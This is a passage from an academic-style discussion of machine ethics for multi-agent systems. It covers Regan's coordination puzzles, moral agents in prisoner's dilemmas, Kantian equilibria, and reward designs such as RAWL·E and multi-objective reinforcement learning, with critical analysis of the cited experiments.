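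The difference matters for the claim that a dialogue will end with the best theory anyone has proposed, as long as the current theory is always among the candidates for the next round. This is true for the total and for maximin, but not for Pareto choice. Suppose the group starts with the amnesty. Someone proposes severe punishment, which is also Pareto optimal, and the choice rule selects it. Someone else then proposes the old rules, which are better than severe punishment for agents 1 and 2, and the choice rule selects those. The group now has rules that are worse for agent 2 than the amnesty and better for nobody. Accepting only changes that make nobody worse off would prevent this, but it would also let any one agent veto a reform.

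Governatori and colleagues also include a random draw among the proposals, as a form of impartiality. The draw is impartial between theories but not between agents, because an agent that submits ten slightly different versions of its favourite theory gets ten chances to win.

A Kantian agent and a utilitarian agent are equally free to propose rules under this procedure, but the choice rule uses only the utilities, except in the random draw. A Kantian agent that proposes a rule against lying can't win by showing that lies fail the generalisation test, and needs honesty to score well instead. The tax evader's interest in avoiding prison also counts as much as the poor agent's interest in a subsidy. The designer sets the choice rule beforehand, and the agents can't propose a different one.

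## When every agent follows a principle and the group still fails it

Even when all the agents in a group accept the same principle and follow it correctly, the group may do worse by that principle than it could have. An example with two agents, each with one button, is enough to show this.

### Two buttons

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, calls the agents Whiff and Poof. Each can push his button or leave it alone, and neither can influence the other. The total value of the result depends on what both do:

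| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Act utilitarianism tells each agent to do whatever has the best consequences in his circumstances, and Whiff's circumstances include what Poof does. Both comply with the theory if they both push, but they also both comply if neither pushes. If Poof doesn't push, Whiff would reduce the total from 6 to 0 by pushing, and the same is true of Poof if Whiff doesn't push. Together they end up with 4 units less than if both had pushed, though neither has done anything wrong by the theory's standards. Xu and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't rule out this failure among their α-fair agents.

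Act utilitarianism at least permits the best outcome. When a group is already doing the best it can, no member can improve the outcome alone, so every member is complying with the principle. Regan concludes that universal compliance is necessary for the best outcome but not sufficient.

Regan agrees with most people that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push, but he denies that act utilitarianism makes it obvious. One can't show that it does by arguing that the two are in the same position, so the theory must require the same act from both, and pushing is the best act for both. Suppose the total is 3 if both push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. By the same reasoning, both should still push, although the best outcome now requires only one of them to push.

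Another suggestion might be that each agent should treat the other as equally likely to push or not. This works in the original case, because pushing has an expected value of 5 and not pushing has 3. But suppose we change one number, so that the total is 5 when Whiff pushes alone. Whiff should still push (7.5 against 3), but Poof now should not (5.5 against 5). The total is then 5, which is less than if neither had pushed.

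Even an agreement to push may not help. If Poof is going to break it, Whiff should break it too, so both comply with act utilitarianism when both break it. The agreement helps only if it changes what each expects the other to do, and Regan finds nothing in act utilitarianism to guarantee that.

Derek Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, replies that this is a puzzle for theorists and hardly a practical problem. He distinguishes the objectively right act, which is what you should do given all the relevant facts, from the subjectively right act, which has the greatest expected value on your evidence. Suppose ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and you don't know which. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine either way. If the shafts are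 equally likely, you should close the third gate, even though you can be certain that one of the other two would have saved all ten.

Parfit says that when we decide what to do, we should aim at subjective rightness. Whiff and Poof can each predict that the other will aim for the outcome worth 10 because it stands out, so each should push. The outcome that stands out needn't be the best one. Suppose two rescuers can save 9 people by meeting at A, 10 by meeting at B or 10 by meeting at C, and nobody otherwise. Both should go to A, because B and C are equally good and nothing singles out either one.

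This works when both agents find the same option obvious and each knows that the other does too. People often agree on what is obvious, but two separately built programs may not. A program that has only seen others leave their buttons alone also has good evidence that the next one will do the same, so by Parfit's own advice it should not push.

To deal with the theoretical complaint, Parfit suggests adding that *we* act rightly only if we produce the best outcome we could produce together. If neither pushes, each acts rightly but together they act wrongly. This is coherent, just as people who are each weak can be strong together. Parfit's addition gives a designer a standard for judging the group, though it doesn't tell Whiff what to do.

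### A prisoner's dilemma with moral agents

The same problem can arise, or disappear, depending on which principle the agents follow. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents chooses whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two egoists both defect, because defecting pays more whatever the other does, and they get 1 each when they could have had 3. Now suppose that both agents care about the *sum* of the payoffs:

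| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6 | 5 |
| **A defects** | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other does, so these agents always cooperate, without needing to know anything about each other. They also cooperate with an egoist, who takes 5 and leaves them with 0. The agent is right by its own principle to accept this, since defecting would reduce the total to 2. But if the two will meet again, defecting might teach the egoist to cooperate, which a table for a single round doesn't show.

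If both agents care about the *minimum*, the table looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 0 | 1 |

This is Regan's case with smaller numbers. When both agents follow maximin, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and each should cooperate only if it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to do so. Against an egoist, a maximin agent defects and gets 1. It is therefore safe from exploitation, but it may get stuck in mutual defection with another maximin agent.

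Agents that care only about *equality* want the gap between the payoffs to be as small as possible:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0 | 5 |
| **A defects** | 5 | 0 |

If two agents follow a principle that requires only equal payoffs, they satisfy it fully when both defect. Each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating, but the payoffs are equal either way, so the principle gives them no reason to prefer cooperation.

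Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a repeated version of this game, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each pair played 10,000 rounds in each of 100 runs. By the end, agents rewarded for the sum always cooperated with each other, and selfish agents always exploited them. Two agents rewarded for equality were defecting against each other in half the runs, about what you would expect if they had no preference between both cooperating and both defecting. Tennant and colleagues report that equality agents slowly became fully cooperative when training lasted longer. That makes sense if their partner always cooperates, but the table doesn't explain why two equality agents would prefer cooperation.

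### Harms too small to notice

Two agents can each see that their choice matters, but in a large group each agent may think that its contribution makes no difference. In Parfit's example of the Harmless Torturers, each of many torturers presses a button that slightly increases the pain of many victims. No victim can feel the effect of any one press, but together the presses cause great suffering. In another example, many wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and each of many people can pour a pint of water into a cart that will serve them all. If imperceptible effects don't matter morally, no torturer does anything wrong and nobody has a reason to give water.

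Parfit thinks very small benefits and harms do count. If there are a thousand wounded men, each donor's pint of water gives each man a thousandth of a pint, which adds up to one pint. A donor could have carried the whole pint to one man instead, and if everyone did that, the men would receive just as much. So Parfit considers the two ways of giving morally equivalent. Similarly, he thinks the torturers act as wrongly as they did in the "Bad Old Days", when each of them tortured a single victim.

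In an earlier book, Parfit also appealed to what the torturers do together, but he now withdraws this explanation. Suppose a torturer's nephew presses the button on a day when the machines are already half primed. Either other torturers primed them, so he is acting as part of a group, or lightning did, so he is acting alone. His press has the same effect on the victims in both cases, and Parfit thinks it is equally wrong.

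A critic can reply that a pain hasn't got worse if nobody can feel the difference. Parfit disagrees but doesn't argue the point. The objection doesn't affect cases where each person causes many others a trivial but real loss, such as a few seconds' delay. A designer may adopt the critic's view by accident. If a well-being measure records only whole points, no single press of a torturer's button will register as a harm.

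Some contributions make no difference, such as a pint added to a water cart that is already full. Parfit compares the possible outcomes to a landscape in which higher ground is better. People on a slope can each improve things alone. In a flat valley, nobody can make a difference alone, but trying does no harm, so even a slight chance that enough others will join in is a reason to contribute. When neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, they are on a lower peak, where trying alone makes things worse. If contributing takes even a little trouble, as voting does, a flat valley becomes a lower peak.

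Regan shows that agents can choose wrongly if they credit each contributor with an equal share of what the group achieves, even though this may seem fairer. Suppose a project needs 60 of 100 people, and anyone who stays out can produce 1 unit of value elsewhere. If the project is worth 110 and 99 people have joined, the last person's share would be 1.1, so she joins, adds nothing and wastes the unit she could have produced elsewhere. If it is worth 50 and 59 people have joined, the next person's share would be only 0.83, so she stays out and the group loses the benefit of 50. In both cases, she would choose correctly if she asked what difference joining would make.

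### Cooperating with whoever else will

Regan's own remedy is a theory that works however many people comply with it. He calls a theory *adaptable* if the agents who comply, whoever they are, always produce the best result they can together, given what everyone else does. In the button case, the theories compare as follows:

| Theory | Total if both comply | Total if only Whiff complies and Poof doesn't push |
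|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 10 or 6 | 6 |
| Do your part in the best plan for everyone | 10 | 0 |
| Cooperative utilitarianism | 10 | 6 |

Regan proves that a theory can't be adaptable if all it does is tell agents which act to choose. Cooperative utilitarianism also tells them how to reach the decision:

1. Be ready to do your part in a joint effort.
2. Find out who else is willing and able to join.
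3. Find out what the others are doing, or how they would respond.
4. Work out the best plan for the cooperators, given what the others do.
5. Do your part in it.

If Poof is a cooperator, Whiff pushes, and if Poof refuses to push, Whiff leaves his own button alone.

The second step requires a lot of knowledge. Regan considers a simpler procedure in which Whiff only checks that Poof is willing and trying to follow it. Poof is trying, but he miscalculates and concludes that only Whiff should push. Whiff follows the procedure correctly, and the result is still 0. So Whiff also needs to know that Poof understands the situation and has correctly identified Whiff as a partner, which depends on what Poof believes about Whiff's beliefs.

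Regan constructs a procedure that handles this in a finite number of steps, but he admits that it would be very difficult to apply in most cases and offers it only to prove that such a theory is logically possible. His definition of adaptability also ignores any drawbacks of going through the procedure. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* points out that the agents needn't have a record of cooperating, as long as each reliably knows that the other is following the procedure this time. Programs that could inspect each other's decision procedures might learn this more easily than people do, provided each could tell that the other was really running the procedure it displayed.

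### A rule for everyone

Rule consequentialists judge acts by rules, and rules by how well things would go if people generally followed them. In the pure form that Regan examines, each agent does its part in the plan that would be best if everyone joined in. An agent needs to know the options and their results, but not what the other agents will do. The weakness of ignoring what others will do is that Whiff must push even when he knows that Poof won't. There may also be several best plans. If it is best for exactly one of the two to push, something else has to determine which one.

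Making the rules conditional doesn't always solve the problem. If each agent is told to push if the other pushes and otherwise not to, both can obey by doing nothing. Another set of rules tells Whiff to push if Poof does and otherwise not to, and tells Poof to push regardless. They can both obey these rules only by both pushing, so the rules count as ideal. The same is true if the roles are reversed. But if Whiff follows the first set and Poof follows the reversed set, neither has to push, and they can end up at 6 again even though each is obeying an ideal set of rules. Each needs to know which rules the other is following, and they can learn this from an established norm.

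Many rule consequentialists choose the rules whose general *acceptance* would have the best effects, which allows for some people breaking them. Rules that suit the typical level of compliance can still be wrong for dealing with a particular partner.

Agents can sometimes do better by ignoring what others will do. Parfit imagines that a credible joker has persuaded each agent that the other will aim for the worse outcome. Act consequentialists will then aim for it too, while followers of the simple rule will ignore the joker and get 10. Parfit replies that people who ignore their evidence about others will lose more often than they gain. This seems likely where only some agents follow the rule, but it could easily be false in a group where nearly all of them do.

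### Choosing as if for everybody

The economist John Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, has each agent ask which action it would like everyone to take. If V is an agent's payoff, an action E\* is a *simple Kantian equilibrium* when, for every agent and every available action E,

V(E\*, …, E\*) ≥ V(E, …, E).

Kim and colleagues use a generalisation test to check whether an agent's reasons would still hold if everyone acted on them. Roemer's agents only compare payoffs and needn't care about anyone else. In the prisoner's dilemma, each prefers the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation to the 1 from mutual defection, so both cooperate.

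Roemer applies the idea to overfishing. Suppose two fishers share a lake, and each catches 12 fish per hour, minus one for every hour the two work in total. If each treats the other's hours as fixed, each fishes for 4 hours and catches 16 fish. If each instead chooses the number of hours they would like both to work, each fishes for 3 hours and catches 18.

The method depends on the agents being in similar positions, because otherwise there is usually no single action that they would all choose for everyone. Even when their positions are identical, taking the same action may not be best. When one push is worth 4 and two are worth 3, the best shared policy is to push with probability 0.8, which gives 3.2 on average. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma rises from 5 to 7, Roemer's agents will each cooperate with probability 5/6, because the chance of being the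 exploiter makes their average payoff slightly higher than if both always cooperated.

The agents also need to know whom they are dealing with. In *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, Curry and Roemer (2012) model a population in which Kantian and self-interested agents meet in random pairs, and the more successful type spreads. If agents can recognise each other's type, the Kantians take over. With the original payoffs, Kantians cooperate with each other for 3 and defect against everyone else for 1, while self-interested agents never get more than 1. If agents can't recognise each other's type, the self-interested agents take over. Against a Kantian who cooperates with everyone, a self-interested agent gets 5 and another Kantian gets 3. Against a self-interested agent, another self-interested agent gets 1 and a cooperating Kantian gets 0. Kantians could use a secret signal to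 find each other, but only until a self-interested agent learned to fake it.

### A central coordinator

The agents could instead let a coordinator choose the plan. If the coordinator controls both buttons, Regan's problem disappears, because only one agent is choosing. If the coordinator only issues instructions, Regan's argument about agreements still applies. Whiff should obey an instruction to push if he expects Poof to obey it, and ignore it if he expects Poof to ignore it. So Whiff needs to know that Poof received the instruction and will follow it, though he no longer has to know how Poof reasons. The instruction may itself lead Whiff to expect this by making one option stand out, as in Parfit's account.

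How much power the coordinator needs depends on what the agents value. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that care about the sum of payoffs need no instruction, and those that care about the minimum payoff or equality need only a believable one. Egoists would still gain 2 by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3, so the coordinator would have to detect defection and impose a penalty of more than 2.

The coordinator also has to know what the agents can do and what the results would be. It may have to ask them, and an egoist has a reason to lie if the answer affects its share. The coordinator can still make a mistake when every agent is honest and obedient. If it wrongly believes that one push is enough and tells only Whiff to push, both agents will do as they were told, and the total will be 0.

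## Building principles into the rewards of learning agents

To build a moral principle into a learning agent through its reward, designers have to turn the principle into a score. The agent will follow the principle only as far as the score captures it.

### A bonus for raising the minimum

The agents in the berry garden learn like this. Woodgate and colleagues call them RAWL·E agents, after Rawls. Before each move, an agent observes its own health and berries, the distance to the nearest berry, and how well off everyone is. An agent's well-being is roughly the number of steps it could survive without finding more food:

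well-being = (health + 0.1 × berries in its bag) / 0.01.

After the move, the agent compares the lowest well-being in the group with what it was before, and computes

F = 0.4 if the lowest has risen, 0 if it is unchanged, −0.4 if it has fallen.

The agent adds F, a bonus or penalty, to the ordinary reward for the move. A neural network learns from these totals to predict which actions will bring the most reward in the long run, and the agent chooses accordingly. Woodgate and colleagues compare the bonus to the happiness of having helped someone and the penalty to guilt.

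But they describe the guilt in two different ways. In their algorithm, an agent loses 0.4 when the lowest well-being falls. In their account of the experiment, it loses 0.4 when it could have raised the lowest well-being and did something else. Suppose an agent with a full bag ignores a starving neighbour, whose well-being stays the same during that move. Under the algorithm the agent loses nothing, but under the other description it loses 0.4. The difference is between making someone worse off and failing to help, and moral philosophers have long argued about how much it matters.

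The algorithm also, oddly, penalises the worst-off agent for being hungry. Each step it takes towards a berry slightly reduces its health, which lowers the minimum, so it receives a penalty of 0.4. Under the other description, it receives the penalty only if it had a better move available. That is closer to maximin, which compares an agent's options rather than the situation before and after it acts. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the published code to see which penalty the agents received.

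Woodgate and colleagues compared RAWL·E agents with ordinary learners, which have no maximin bonus but do earn something for throwing berries:

| Event | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Find a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Eat a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Throw a berry to another agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raise the lowest well-being | 0 | 0.4 |
| Incur the maximin penalty | 0 | −0.4 |
| Survive to the end | 1.0 | 1.0 |
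| Die | −1.0 | −1.0 |

An ordinary agent with one berry and a starving neighbour gets an immediate reward of 1.0 for eating the berry and 0.5 for throwing it to the neighbour. A RAWL·E agent gets a bonus for helping the worst-off neighbour, which raises the reward for throwing to 0.9. If it incurs the penalty for not helping, eating earns 0.4, so throwing brings the larger immediate reward.

The researchers cut the RAWL·E agents' rewards for finding and eating berries so that these agents wouldn't receive more reward overall. This is reasonable, but it also makes throwing a berry relatively more attractive, no matter who catches it. A third group with the lower rewards but no maximin bonus would have shown how much of the change in behaviour came from maximin.

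### What the berry agents learned

Each agent keeps a list of its behaviours, each of which pairs a condition with an action, such as "if my health is high, I have a medium number of berries and a neighbour's well-being is low, throw". The agent scores each behaviour by multiplying the number of times it has used the behaviour by the reward received, and discounts the score as the behaviour gets older. When the list is too long, the agent drops the behaviours with the lowest scores. Once 90% of the agents have the same behaviour on their lists, the program adds it to a shared list of norms.

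RAWL·E agents used cooperative norms more often than ordinary agents, with an average count of 41.9 against 26.3 in the allotment garden. Their norms also covered more situations. For example, one norm in the version with tall and short agents was "if health is high, throw", which applies regardless of anyone's need.

These are norms only in a weak sense. In the published algorithm, the shared list records habits that the agents happen to have in common. It doesn't affect what an agent does next, since the network chooses the action from what the agent observes, and agents don't punish each other for breaking a norm.

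Woodgate and colleagues then ran each society of four agents through 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps. In the allotment garden, the averages were as follows:

| Measure | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Gini index of berries eaten | 0.14 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | Yes |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | No |
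| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | Yes |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | No |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 | Yes |

Inequality halved and the lowest well-being rose by about half, partly because the agents got better at what they were rewarded for. Total well-being rose too, so the group didn't have to give any up to share it more equally. The societies survived less than one step longer, an effect Woodgate and colleagues class as negligible. In the garden with tall and short agents, the gains were smaller, with the Gini index of well-being falling from 0.12 to 0.07 and the lowest well-being rising from 5.81 to 7.69. The researchers think this is because those agents had less room and got in each other's way.

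The results for berries eaten are weaker. The worst-fed agent and the group as a whole both ate slightly more, but both differences could be due to chance. Even so, the researchers cite higher berry consumption in their summary as the sign that social welfare improved. They also give the ordinary agents' total well-being in the text as 20.60, which is actually the number of berries the RAWL·E agents ate. The correct figure, in the table, is 51.50.

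A bigger puzzle is that the listed settings don't fit the results. According to the paper, agents start with 5.0 health and lose 0.01 per step, so an agent that never ate would still have 4.5 after 50 steps, yet the average society died out before then. The experiment must have used different settings, perhaps the loss of 0.1 per step that the researchers also tried. This doesn't undermine the comparison, provided that both societies had the same settings, but it makes the sizes of the effects hard to interpret.

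### Moral rewards in three dilemmas

RAWL·E agents all follow the same principle. Tennant and colleagues, whose prisoner's dilemma experiments came up in the previous section, gave different agents different moral rewards and let them learn against each other. Each agent knows only what the two of them did in the last round. In the prisoner's dilemma, their rewards for a single round are:

| Agent | Both cooperate | It cooperates, partner defects | It defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
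|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: its own payoff | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian: the sum of payoffs | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality: 1 − (gap ÷ sum) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness: 5 for cooperating | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A fifth, "deontological" agent gets a reward of −5 if it defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. A sixth agent's reward combines equality and kindness.

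The deontological reward permits retaliation, because once the partner has defected, the agent gets 0 whatever it does next. Yet these agents went on cooperating with selfish partners, who exploited them in every run. The reward does not explain this. Their cooperation probably results from how the program chooses between actions with equal scores, in which case it has little to do with duty.

The mixed agent behaved just like the kindness agent, even though its reward for equality gives it a reason to avoid being exploited. With equal weights on the two virtues and kindness rescaled to 1, it gets 0.7 for cooperating with a defector and 0.5 for defecting.

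Tennant and colleagues also tried two other games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, but each would like the other to be the one who cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, both do best by cooperating, but cooperating alone is risky. The first number in each pair below is the agent's own payoff:

| Game | Both cooperate | It cooperates, partner defects | It defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
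|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5, 5 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the Volunteer's Dilemma, pairs of agents rewarded for equality ended up defecting against each other in 40% of runs, so both received the worst payoff in the game. Against most other partners, the equality agents sometimes exploited cooperation, so over a whole run they produced less equal payoffs than agents with other moral rewards did. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to slow learning.

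Slow learning may have affected the selfish agents as well. The utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always cooperated by the end of training. Against a partner that always cooperates in the Volunteer's Dilemma, a selfish agent gets 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating, but it cooperated in more than 40% of runs. In the Stag Hunt it gets 5 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, but it defected in up to 43% of runs. A fully trained selfish agent would have chosen the higher payoff in both games. The results are therefore weak evidence that moral agents are fairly safe from exploitation in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

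In all three games, cooperating raises the sum of payoffs whatever the partner does. A utilitarian agent and an agent that is simply rewarded for cooperating will therefore behave identically, so the experiment can't show whether an agent has learned to promote the general good or just to choose the action labelled "cooperate".

### The same rewards for a language model

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned a language model, which means training an existing model further. The model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and received utilitarian or deontological rewards for its choices. The researchers found that it could unlearn a selfish strategy it had picked up in earlier training. They then tested it on four games it hadn't trained on.

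Some of what it had learned carried over, but the model trained on utilitarian rewards kept cooperating even where cooperation lowered the total and a utilitarian would have defected. During training, "cooperate" and "maximise the total" had earned exactly the same reward, and the model seems to have learned something closer to "cooperate". Training on games where the two rules disagree would be an obvious remedy, though the designer has to anticipate the disagreements.

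*MoralReason* (2025) argues that success on the new games is poor evidence that the model has learned a general moral framework, because the games resemble the training game and the training was long. It also criticises the rewards for depending only on the model's choice and not on its reasoning, so a model that cooperates for a terrible reason can still receive the full reward.

A designer can also train an agent on examples of correct choices instead of using rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) takes utility functions from economics, one for a purely self-interested agent and one for a morally motivated agent, and computes what each would choose in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to reproduce those choices. This is simpler than trial and error, but a model trained on correct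 answers in one game can fail to learn the principle behind them. *MoralReason* groups this work with Tennant's as tied to particular games.

### One reward for each value

A RAWL·E agent receives a reward of 0.8 for eating and 0.4 for helping, so its designers have valued one improvement for the worst-off half as much as a meal. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that putting different objectives on one scale implicitly makes such comparisons. Rawls gives no such weights. Vamplew et al. (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also warn that a single reward may not be adequate when values or stakeholders conflict. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate reward for each objective, and the designer specifies separately how to combine them.

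Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, start with two rewards, one for the agent's own task and an ethical reward for a moral value. They define a moral value as a set of norms, which require, permit or forbid actions, together with a function that rates actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). They use both because some actions, such as charity, are good without being obligatory. The ethical reward is −1 for each norm the agent violates, plus the rating of any praiseworthy action.

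In one example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It gets a reward of 20 for arriving and −1 for every other step. It also gets an ethical reward of −1 for throwing the rubbish at a passer-by, 1 for putting it in a bin, and 0 for throwing it harmlessly aside, which is permitted.

Suppose using the bin adds three steps to the journey. The agent loses 3 points of task reward and gains 1 point of ethical reward by using it, so an agent that adds the two will leave the rubbish on the ground. If the designer multiplies the ethical reward by more than 3, the agent will use the bin. Rodriguez-Soto's group look for the smallest multiplier that guarantees an agent will behave as ethically as possible and, within that limit, do its task as well as it can.

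Maximising the ethical reward provably leads to ethical behaviour, provided that the agent can obey all the norms and be as praiseworthy as possible at the same time. The proof needs this condition because an agent that could reach two more pieces of rubbish only by hitting somebody would gain 2 and lose 1, so it would break the norm to maximise its reward.

They also set aside true moral dilemmas, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that if there are good arguments for every option, a machine that picks the wrong one can do no more harm than a human would. Even if he is right, the agent still needs some way of picking.

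Rodriguez-Soto's group separates what is good from what is required, and by their own account the agent is permitted to throw the rubbish harmlessly aside. But they define ethical behaviour as following the norms *and* acting in the most praiseworthy way, so the only ethical option is to use the bin. This result is strange because it in effect turns a good deed into a duty. They reply in a footnote that readers should treat this definition as an assumption needed for the proofs, much as game theorists assume that people always maximise utility. The demand may be harmless for a machine, since we don't usually worry about asking too much of one. It would matter more if the agent's task were urgent and someone were waiting for the agent.

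### Values in strict order

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extend the method to several values in a strict order of priority. The agent first looks for the policies that do best by the top value. Among those it keeps the ones that do best by the next value, and so on down the list. Their illustration has four actions and three values, which are in order of priority here:

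| Action | First value | Second value | Third value | Plain sum | Sum with weights 4, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | −2 | 7 | 33 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 47 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 26 |

Actions 2 and 3 tie on the first value, and action 3 scores higher on the second, so the strict order selects action 3. The plain sum does too. Without action 3, the strict order would select action 2, but the plain sum would select action 4. The weighted sum agrees with the strict order throughout.

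Rodriguez-Soto's group prove that such weights always exist when the environment has a finite number of states and actions. It may seem odd that a weighted sum, which allows any value to be traded for any other, can reproduce an order that forbids all such trades. The explanation is that a finite environment contains only so much temptation. Suppose the best bargain on offer is 50 points of the lower value for each point of the higher one. Any weight above 50 on the higher value makes that bargain unattractive, and every other bargain too. In symbols, the weight must exceed the largest value of

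(gain in the lower value) / (loss in the higher value)

among all the policies that do worse by the higher value. For three or more values, the proof repeats this step, combining the lower values into one and then adding the next.

To find the weights, the program first computes the policies that are best under some set of positive weights. It picks the best of these under the strict order, then solves for small weights that make that policy optimal. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train on the resulting single reward. The program handled environments with up to seven objectives and almost a million states in under five hours, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of values. In *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) are working on a version that needs less computation. It uses deep learning and has only two objectives, with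 safety always ahead of the task.

The guarantee is valuable because the designer no longer has to guess the weights, but it covers only the step from rewards to behaviour. If the rewards define safety incorrectly, the agent will learn to follow the incorrect definition. The weights are also correct only for the environment that the program analysed. If a new shortcut offers 60 points of the lower value for each point of the higher one, a weight of 51 is no longer enough.

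Other learning agents can change the environment in the same way. In the rubbish example, only one agent learns, and the passer-by follows a fixed routine. If the passer-by also learned, the temptations facing the first agent would change with the passer-by's behaviour. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025) propose using these methods to design an organisation's protocols and train its members to respect its values. This task is closer to the problem that multi-agent systems pose.

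### Cake or death

Knoks and Slavkovik examine three designs to try to determine whether building principles into an agent's rewards makes the agent moral. They look for a reward function that represents morality separately from the agent's self-interest. Given such a function, one can call an action morally good because its moral reward is positive, or a policy morally right because it maximises moral reward over time. They think "morally good" and "morally right" have nothing to refer to if the design lacks this function.

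David Abel and colleagues' "Cake or Death" passes this first test. An agent doesn't know whether the ethical thing to do is to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. Baking earns 1 if it is right, and killing earns 3 if it is right. The agent can ask a companion which is right before it acts. Asking earns 0, as does choosing wrongly. If the two possibilities are equally likely, baking at once is worth 0.5 on average, killing at once 1.5, and asking first 2. The agent therefore asks first, which Abel's group consider the sensible policy.

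Knoks and Slavkovik reply that the sensible policy in one of the two states is to kill three people, which the reward function makes the morally best thing to do. The numbers also have the unpleasant consequence that an agent with nobody to ask should kill. Knoks and Slavkovik also object that the agent's policy is moral only incidentally, because the agent maximises the reward it *expects*, which has little to do with what is morally right.

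Abel's group have a good answer to that last objection. Parfit's mining case suggests that you should go by expected value when you don't know the facts, and an agent that doesn't know what morality requires might reasonably do the same. They could add that the example is partly a joke, and that it includes killing only as something the agent hasn't yet ruled out. But the example still shows how little the formal apparatus contributes, because a reward function called "ethical" can have any content, and the agent will pursue it with equal diligence.

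### Pac-Man and the ghosts

The second design is Noothigattu and colleagues' Pac-Man agent, which learned to avoid eating ghosts. In the ordinary game, Pac-Man gets 10 points for a dot, 500 for clearing the board and 200 for eating a frightened ghost. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a different reward from demonstrations, with about −0.97 for eating a ghost and 0.55 for clearing the board. They trained one policy on this reward and another on the ordinary points. A third component switches between the two policies during play, and the designer can adjust it to favour sparing ghosts or scoring points.

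Knoks and Slavkovik object that the learned reward mixes the prohibition with the goal of winning. It represents neither morality nor self-interest, so they see no principled basis for calling Pac-Man's behaviour moral or immoral.

This seems too strict. Noothigattu's group don't call their policy moral, as Knoks and Slavkovik admit, and we can judge an agent by a standard that isn't built into it. If eating ghosts is wrong, we can count the ghosts that Pac-Man eats. Similarly, we say that a shopkeeper who gives correct change only to protect his reputation has still done the right thing. But the mixed reward does prevent us from learning from Pac-Man itself which moves it made to spare the ghosts and which it made to raise the score. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to change the moral part without affecting the rest.

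### Should the order ever change?

The ordered values of Rodriguez-Soto's group do best of the three. A separate reward for each value lets a designer mark an action as good in one respect and bad in another. Knoks and Slavkovik still have two objections.

One problem with ranking values in a strict order is that the order never changes. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet someone for dinner, but that doesn't mean welfare always matters more than promises. If you could spare a stranger a slight headache by breaking an important promise, you should probably keep the promise. A strict order with welfare first requires you to break it, because even the smallest gain in welfare outweighs breaking any promise. Similarly, a self-driving car that put safety first and counted every slight risk would never drive at all.

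Rodriguez-Soto's group say that priorities can depend on the application. They note that medical ethicists treat autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice as equally important at the outset, but commonly give some of them priority in particular contexts. That allows one order for a car and another for a hospital robot, but it doesn't help when the same agent needs different orders for different situations, such as the drowning child and the headache.

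A better reply is that the designer controls the rewards as well as the order. If the welfare reward excludes slight headaches, the agent will keep its promise. If the safety reward counts only real dangers, the car can drive. This works, but the designer now weighs values against each other in deciding what counts as a slight headache, and that judgement is no longer visible in the strict order. A fixed order is easiest to defend for grave prohibitions. A robot sent to buy something should never steal it, however much time that would save, and few people would want an exception.

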